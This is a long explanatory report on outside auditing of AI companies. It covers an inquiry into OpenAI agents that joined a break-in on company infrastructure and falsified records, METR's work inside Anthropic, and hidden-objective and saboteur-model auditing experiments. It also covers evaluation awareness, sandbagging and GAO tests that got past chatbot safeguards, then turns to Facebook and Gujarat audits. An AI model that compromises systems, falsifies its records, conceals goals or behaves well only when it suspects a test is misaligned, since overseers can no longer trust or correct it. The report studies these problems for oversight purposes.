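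The investigators never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change with future models. Using another company's model might reduce the risk of collusion, but OpenAI would then have to reveal its secrets to a competitor's system. More time would also help, and METR has since begun a longer stay at Anthropic.

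### Was it independent?

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood, where Greenblatt works, criticised the investigation's scope. He told the newspaper that it "only covered a small part of the things that went on here". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company was fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse. She said outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

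Some readers said the report was not independent at all. OpenAI chose the questions, supplied the computing power, could redact the text, and will decide whether to invite the same investigators after the next incident.

The investigators concede in a footnote that knowing they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders again affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. In their defence, they point out that OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions and sent more data when asked.

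The defence is convincing on the main facts, because nobody trying to please OpenAI would have looked for falsified records or published that 700 of its agents had joined a break-in. It is less convincing on the wording. A reader who learns that the authors softened some passages, or may have, cannot tell which ones.

The statement about redactions was also a concession from OpenAI. In the same weeks, METR and Redwood were reviewing the company's monitoring system under a separate agreement that did not let them independently disclose what OpenAI removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. By November OpenAI had accepted a further limit. Its agreement with Apollo Research, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, does not let it request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

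### What it would take to find the cause

The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its own list of requirements for finding the root cause of an incident like this. It wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations, and interview staff. They should have complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked. They should also be able to search the training data, for example to see how often similar incidents occurred during training. For a more thorough investigation, they would remove parts of that data, retrain the model and see whether its behavior changed. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

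In August the investigators had nearly complete transcripts for one week and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had no access to the training data, and the origin of the behavior was outside the investigation's scope. They also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain the model, but it meant the investigators could not test whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse.

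## Evaluators working inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised a similar arrangement a month earlier in an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its compute, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and share evidence and conclusions with the public.

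### What METR can see and publish

The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. These conversations could prove more useful than the laptops, because an employee may mention a problem that an evaluator would not have known to look for.

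Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal, as long as it does not reveal the removed information. Anthropic had wanted more control. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking a significant say over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

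Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could keep a damning review private. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, with similar publishing rights and much deeper access.

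METR takes no payment from Anthropic beyond free tokens, as at OpenAI, and this policy covers all its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It can afford this because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR therefore does not need Anthropic's money, though it still needs the company's permission to work inside it.

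### Paying Accenture

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Accenture, the consulting firm. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will try to make the models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess whether they act as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

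The arrangement is still vague. In its 18 September announcement, Anthropic promised embedded specialists access "comparable to an employee's" but said the details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. By October, Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

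The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude, and that the companies would develop products based on it for Accenture's clients. Amodei said tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the tool's largest deployment so far. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, it would be reporting a problem with a product that its parent company helps to sell.

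On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, a frontier AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, and the evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with the company or accept any payment that depends on its findings.

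Accenture fails the condition on other business. It could satisfy the condition on payment with a flat fee, but Anthropic would still decide whether to hire it again. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet those criteria because it is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but they do not address an evaluator that profits when the product does well. METR has no comparable business with Anthropic, although David Sacks's complaint about METR's ties to the company's investors and staff would apply here too.

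### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed account so far of what outsiders can learn inside Anthropic. It came from a separate project that METR began on 12 August, two months before the embedding announcement. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research, and whether any bottleneck was likely to stop it. If AI makes AI development much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them.

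Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a list of data from METR's report that includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in the subject collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the results. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

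The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The choice of method adds more uncertainty. When METR analysed the data in other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress were too low, which would exaggerate the recent change, or because other companies tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice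 as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and improvement could be slower on messier work where answers are harder to check.

This estimate required non-public information. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. However, METR relied on Anthropic to tell it which models to include. If Anthropic had left out a model that turned out badly, the trend could look steeper than it was.

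METR is less sure why progress sped up. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes were important in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and does little research entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

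In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. This is the most dramatic evidence, but also some of the weakest. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave it very little weight because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is different from a company's. For example, if a project's time is split equally between people's work and waiting for experiments, making the people 12 times as fast without speeding up the experiments makes the whole project less than twice as fast.

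*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most, but not all, of the METR researchers who worked on the assessment accepted the estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions internal disagreements. The team had not expected to find much acceleration, which counts in the estimate's favour, according to thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked with METR on the OpenAI investigation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

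### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic had already published several figures of its own, which are easy to compare wrongly. METR's figure of 1.9 measures Anthropic's current progress against its past progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast the same research would go without AI, and said the work was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026).

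Both could be true. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes 1.9, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Then AI adds 0.72 units, and without it the company would make 1.18. AI is therefore making the research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, even though progress has nearly doubled. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because this calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025.

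In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document that Anthropic publishes with a model) estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. "Speed-up" could refer to either comparison, and 1.5 is a minimum, so it does not contradict METR's estimate. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included data from newer, unreleased models. The differences between 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are therefore not evidence that research sped up that much in a few weeks.

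METR also reviewed Anthropic's August statement, which was closer to a strict audit because there was a claim to check. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

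The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two. Anthropic did tell readers that it had become less confident because its models were outgrowing its tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May, finding that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

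Anthropic wrote the threshold, judges whether its models have crossed it, and decides what to do if they have. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, responded to METR on the day of publication in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

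### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

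The benchmark result is the easiest for readers to check, because METR gives the confidence interval and the estimates it got by other methods, and the graph shows how much the trend depends on the unreleased models. Readers still have to trust those models' scores, which nobody outside can test. They also have to trust METR on compute, because they would need Anthropic's figures to confirm that growth in compute had not accelerated. The 80% attributed to AI is a judgement by people who have seen the data, and readers who haven't seen it can do little except accept or doubt that judgement.

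METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. Whether the acceleration continues depends largely on these bottlenecks, so this finding has the most serious implications. It is also the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR itself is not confident in the finding, since its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information.

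thezvi thinks METR is implying that there is a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to put it together. It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and news that its models are improving twice as fast might attract investors as well as worry regulators.

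McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious argument, since competitors would want to know how one company doubled its pace. But it applies only to publishing the evidence. Anthropic could still show it in confidence to a government, or to a second evaluator who could say whether METR had interpreted it reasonably. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

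Each additional reader also adds a place from which secrets could leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

The terms Anthropic announced in October should lead to fewer redactions, because the company must now fit each one into a defined category and METR can object in public. But if one of the categories covers anything that might help a competitor build models faster, Anthropic could remove much the same evidence again.

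### Six people and the bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. Krell expects the METR staff to spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic's employees write, and to miss things as a result.

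He is right that six people can't cover a whole company, but they may not need to. The assessment of Anthropic's research took about 28 weeks of one person's work and produced an estimate that nobody could have made from outside. Six people could complete roughly ten studies of that size in a year if they did nothing else. That is enough to investigate the most important questions if they choose well, but far too few to establish that Anthropic has no serious problem they haven't heard about. Even completing ten depends on Anthropic's staff continuing to collect much of the data for them.

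Evaluators who stay can also check whether the company has fixed the problems they found. The outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer had not verified the fixes the company reported.

Bank examiners also have legal powers that Anthropic could not give METR by admitting more people. They work for a regulator and can demand a bank's records. They keep most of their findings secret too, but the regulator reads the full report and can order the bank to change. METR needs Anthropic's consent to see records and has to rely on public pressure if it finds something wrong.

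## Testing the model itself: planted objectives and covert government tests

METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on interviews and company records. An auditor can also test the model directly. What she learns depends on how much of the model's internals she can inspect.

With black-box access, an auditor can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes first. Grey-box access also lets her see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each word, and may let her train the model further. White-box access includes the weights, so she can study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Brundage and colleagues put training data, source code and the company's own test results in a separate category, outside-the-box access. A regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box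 access unless the company cooperates, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026).

Black-box results depend heavily on the tester's technique, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible requests, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out. More resources can partly make up for this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that extra data or computing power could make some important audits possible even where a company refuses deeper access.

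### An objective planted on purpose

Auditors of a real model rarely learn what they missed. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it.

The fault concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. Marks and colleagues trained their model on made-up documents describing flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend bottled water. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It began to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models and not just a few odd habits. They also trained it to conceal this objective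 when questioned.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, picking out recognisable concepts in the activations, and getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation, where its text revealed more. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

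The fourth team would have had to notice several seemingly harmless quirks, such as a stray recommendation of bottled water, among many ordinary answers and guess what connected them, while someone searching the training data could find a document that described the flaws outright. But only one team lacked this access, so skill or luck may also have played a part. The experiment also overstates how well searching training data works, because a real model that picked up a bad objective by accident may have no document that explains it.

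Unlike people, AI agents can play the same game more than once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the objective in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were crucial to finding the objective. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent.

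### Harder cases

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, for instance, and others give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half the models learned their behavior from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All 56 then had further training to stop them confessing. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and succeeded if any was right.

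With ordinary chat, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% by having a second model write the beginnings of many texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse, and one did much worse than chat alone.

This seems to contradict the game with four teams, where only the team without internal access failed. But the agent in *AuditBench* could not search the training data, which had been so useful in that game. It also made poor use of what its tools found. For example, when it tested models that cheated on programming tasks, a tool that examined their internals picked up concepts related to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. The result is therefore weak evidence about what skilled people with full access could do.

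How a model had learned its behavior also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the hardest. The hardest had learned from example conversations, and their later training had explicitly penalized confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group future frontier models will resemble. Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier than a real audit, where the auditor has no answer key to show which of her ten suspicions is correct. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an even harder case, in which black-box auditors could not detect a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served.

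Anthropic has also run a blind trial of the audit it performs on its own models before release, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five. A researcher who reviews such results in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to go through them, and he identified every model correctly.

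On its own, the agent flagged only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but its overall report on the other two models left it out. Their average scores also looked no worse than those of the benign models, so someone had to read the worst conversations to catch them.

These models were easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. But they mostly sabotaged work for Anthropic or similar programming tasks, so an outsider who tested them on other things might have noticed nothing.

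In one test, a supposed employee pressed a saboteur model to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur refused, after reasoning that this might be a test and that passing would earn it more freedom for sabotage later. The auditor could read this reasoning, which would be possible even at AAL-1. The model would have appeared to follow the rules if the auditor had seen only its answer.

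### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. Its investigators used ordinary paid accounts and did not ask the developers for access. The companies did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO published the results on 18 November.

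MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario in which an explosive device would cause mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. All four resisted to some extent, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past this and had usable information from every chatbot in less than 12 hours.

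They then combined this information with outside sources and their own experience into plans, consulted experts, and judged the plans largely viable. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one chatbot proposed a date on which the intended event was not taking place, and some of the chatbots' maps were wrong. GAO withheld the prompts, the methods its investigators used to get past the safeguards, and the name of the chatbot that produced each result.

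GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between chatbots. One test per chatbot is too few to estimate how often its safeguards fail, but a single failure shows that they can. The four results together also give some evidence about the rate, because if investigators like these succeeded only half the time, they would succeed in all four tests about 6% of the time.

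The companies also objected to the timing. In Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson points out that GAO tested an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. The objection is fair when someone cites the tests as a description of today's chatbots. But GAO did not verify OpenAI's result, and the replay shows only that the old requests now work less well, not how the model would handle the new ones an attacker would try.

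Anthropic's best objection was that GAO had no baseline. The investigators did not measure how far a person could get with an ordinary web search, so they could not say how much the chatbots had added. GAO accepted that a comparison of this kind would have value, but said its work was not meant to measure how much time the chatbots saved. The tests therefore show that the safeguards did not hold back the information, but it is unclear how much more dangerous that made anyone.

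GAO kept its methods secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests, and even the companies may struggle to do so. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

### What a clean result is worth

If the investigators had found no way past the safeguards, GAO could have reported only that this team failed with these scenarios in the time it had. Another team might still find a way quickly.

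Experiments with planted faults give a rough idea of what a clean result is worth, because they measure how often a method finds something that is really there. Imagine an auditor who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Her method never raises a false alarm, and it would find the objective, if there is one, with probability d. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

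0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

If the auditor's method detects hidden objectives 58% of the time, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to 4.5%. If the detection rate is 22%, roughly the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. If the method can't detect this kind of objective at all, the chance stays at 10% however often the auditor repeats the test. A confirmed discovery raises it to 100%.

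Misbehaviour found in a test also needs careful interpretation. If a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon, the safeguard has failed whatever the setting. But *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may misbehave in an invented scenario because it has recognised that nothing real is at stake. It might not do the same in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

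The opposite case, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, is more worrying for an auditor. Li and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally.

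Each model's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but Anthropic has since replaced it with newer models that may well be better at recognizing tests.

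The figures are less exact than they look. In one part of the study, all the models, regardless of developer, tended to rate conversations with Claude as more like real use. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not reflect how any one company's customers use its models. The method also assumes that models answer honestly. Because it asks them directly, it measures whether they can recognise a test, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

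The evidence on whether models act differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). But Li and colleagues cite several studies, including one in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which altering the activations associated with evaluation awareness changed the model's behavior on safety matters. Both findings could be right, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If so, how often a model mentions tests is a poor guide to how much the tests can be trusted.

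*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs referred to being tested often enough to make the results unreliable. Admitting that it could not tell whether the model was aligned was more honest than issuing a clean report, but such an admission doesn't by itself stop a company from releasing the model.

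Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In testing, it then misbehaves only 0.1% of the time. An auditor who runs 299 tests expects a 95% chance of catching it, but her actual chance is 26%. The effect is the same as if a company had deleted nine-tenths of the violations from its records before she sampled them. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would catch it.

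A cautious model could hide its misbehaviour from auditors even if it was not good at recognising tests. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it could misbehave only when it was certain that a situation was real. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so that the auditor underestimated them.

### Possible remedies

An auditor with white-box access can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations, it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because they had planted the difference themselves, they could tell that the adjustment worked. An auditor who tried this on a commercial model and saw no change would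 not know whether the model was safe or the adjustment had failed. Most outsiders can't try it because they do not have the weights.

Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code that models work with in real use. Their measure of how well the tests passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. Perhaps the artificial tests had already measured cheating accurately, or perhaps the models could still tell they were being tested. Outside auditors would also need the company to hand over these materials. GAO got much of this realism without them by using ordinary accounts, but it could only test what any customer can reach.

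Auditors can also monitor real use, which shows directly how a model behaves outside tests, even if it sometimes mistakes a real conversation for one. Researchers and users outside a company often see behavior that may never appear in controlled tests, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Businesses that build on another company's model hold logs of what people asked it and what it did, and an auditor could request these without going through the model's developer. The logs have to be accurate, and that is not certain, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records in July.

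Monitoring may also come too late to prevent harm. In the GAO tests, one company suspended an investigator's account after suspicious exchanges, but only after the testing was over and the investigators had the information they sought.

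## Who chooses and pays the auditor: Facebook and the factories of Gujarat

GAO could report whatever it found because none of the four companies had hired it. Most auditors depend on the company they examine, which chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. Facebook's privacy assessments worked this way and missed the company's best-known privacy scandal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers measured how much the same arrangement distorted pollution audits, and how much the audits improved when the researchers changed it.

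### Facebook writes its own test

In 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against deceptive business practices, accused Facebook of sharing information that users had been told they could keep private. Facebook settled, and the final order, issued in August 2012, required it to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years.

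FTC officials called these assessments audits and expected a lot from them. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) reports that one official predicted an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Megan Gray used to work at the FTC. When her study appeared, she was at DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, and the study criticises Google's assessments as well as Facebook's. She had only redacted versions of the assessments.

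Facebook chose and paid the accounting firm PwC. It also chose the type of assessment, an attestation, which starts from managers' assertions about their company. Facebook's managers described its privacy controls (its policies and procedures for dealing with privacy risks) and wrote the criteria for judging them. PwC then looked for evidence that the controls existed and worked as described. PwC openly stated that "Facebook management developed the company-specific criteria".

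Such a test can be very easy to pass. Google's had seven points, including that the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. An auditor who reports having tested a control may only have interviewed an employee who repeated the managers' claims. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. The certifier confirms that the athlete cleared it, but nobody else knows how high it was.

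American accountants already had a detailed set of privacy principles that the assessors could have used. Facebook told the FTC that it had adopted these principles as a benchmark, but Gray found that Facebook's criteria did not reflect them. Gizmodo reports that Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, criticized FTC staff who called the assessments audits.

### What PwC concluded and what Facebook knew

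In its report for the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. During that period, in December 2015, *The Guardian* had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, had collected the data through a personality quiz app. About 300,000 people installed the app, which also gathered information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. Facebook told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. It did not begin notifying the affected users until April 2018.

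The public version of the report does not show whether Facebook told PwC about any of this. PwC's conclusion may even have been correct under the criteria it applied. Kogan collected most of the data in 2014, before the audit period began, and by spring 2015 Facebook had stopped apps from collecting information about users' friends in this way. If the criteria did not cover what outside developers had done with data they already held, every control could have worked as described while Cambridge Analytica still had the data.

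Gray argues that a privacy audit should begin with a map of where personal information goes, and she saw no sign that the companies had made one. A map would have shown data flowing to thousands of outside developers. It would not have shown Kogan passing the data on, because that happened outside Facebook's systems. But an assessor with the map could have asked Facebook which developers had broken its rules and how it had checked that they deleted the data. From December 2015, Facebook knew of at least one such developer. Gray thinks assessments based on managers' assertions rarely uncover problems the company has overlooked, but here the company knew about the problem and the assessment still did not reveal it.

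Facebook said in March 2018 that it had respected users' privacy settings and rejected any suggestion that it had violated the order. The order required only procedures generally accepted in PwC's profession, and PwC could point to the profession's rules, which recommend the detailed privacy principles but do not require them. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, PwC appeared to concede to *The New York Times* that an assessment certifies compliance with a standard the company sets itself. This is a reasonable defence of PwC's work, but it also means that the FTC's order allowed an assessment that could not do what FTC officials had promised.

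A clean assessment can even protect the company from the regulator. In 2015, FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued in another case that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. But the FTC could still reject an assessment. In 2017 it took action against another company, Upromise, partly because Upromise's assessments were too narrow.

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The assessor must now gather and test evidence independently and may not rely primarily on what managers assert. Facebook still pays the assessor, but the FTC approves the choice and can remove the assessor, who reports to both the FTC and a committee of independent directors. The new rules probably made the assessments more critical, since when the FTC proposed tightening the order again in 2023, it cited gaps and weaknesses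 that the new assessor had found. Meta (2024), Facebook's parent company, replied that it had "More Than Satisfied Every Requirement" of the order's section on its privacy programme, but it redacted most of the supporting argument from the public version.

### The factories of Gujarat

The Facebook case cannot show how much of the failure was due to the company choosing and paying its assessor, because there is no comparable case with a different arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such a comparison for pollution audits.

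Since 1996, the more polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which visits three times a year to measure the pollutants in the factory's air and waste water. The factory hired and paid the firm. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for a false report. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and mostly filed them as a formality. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

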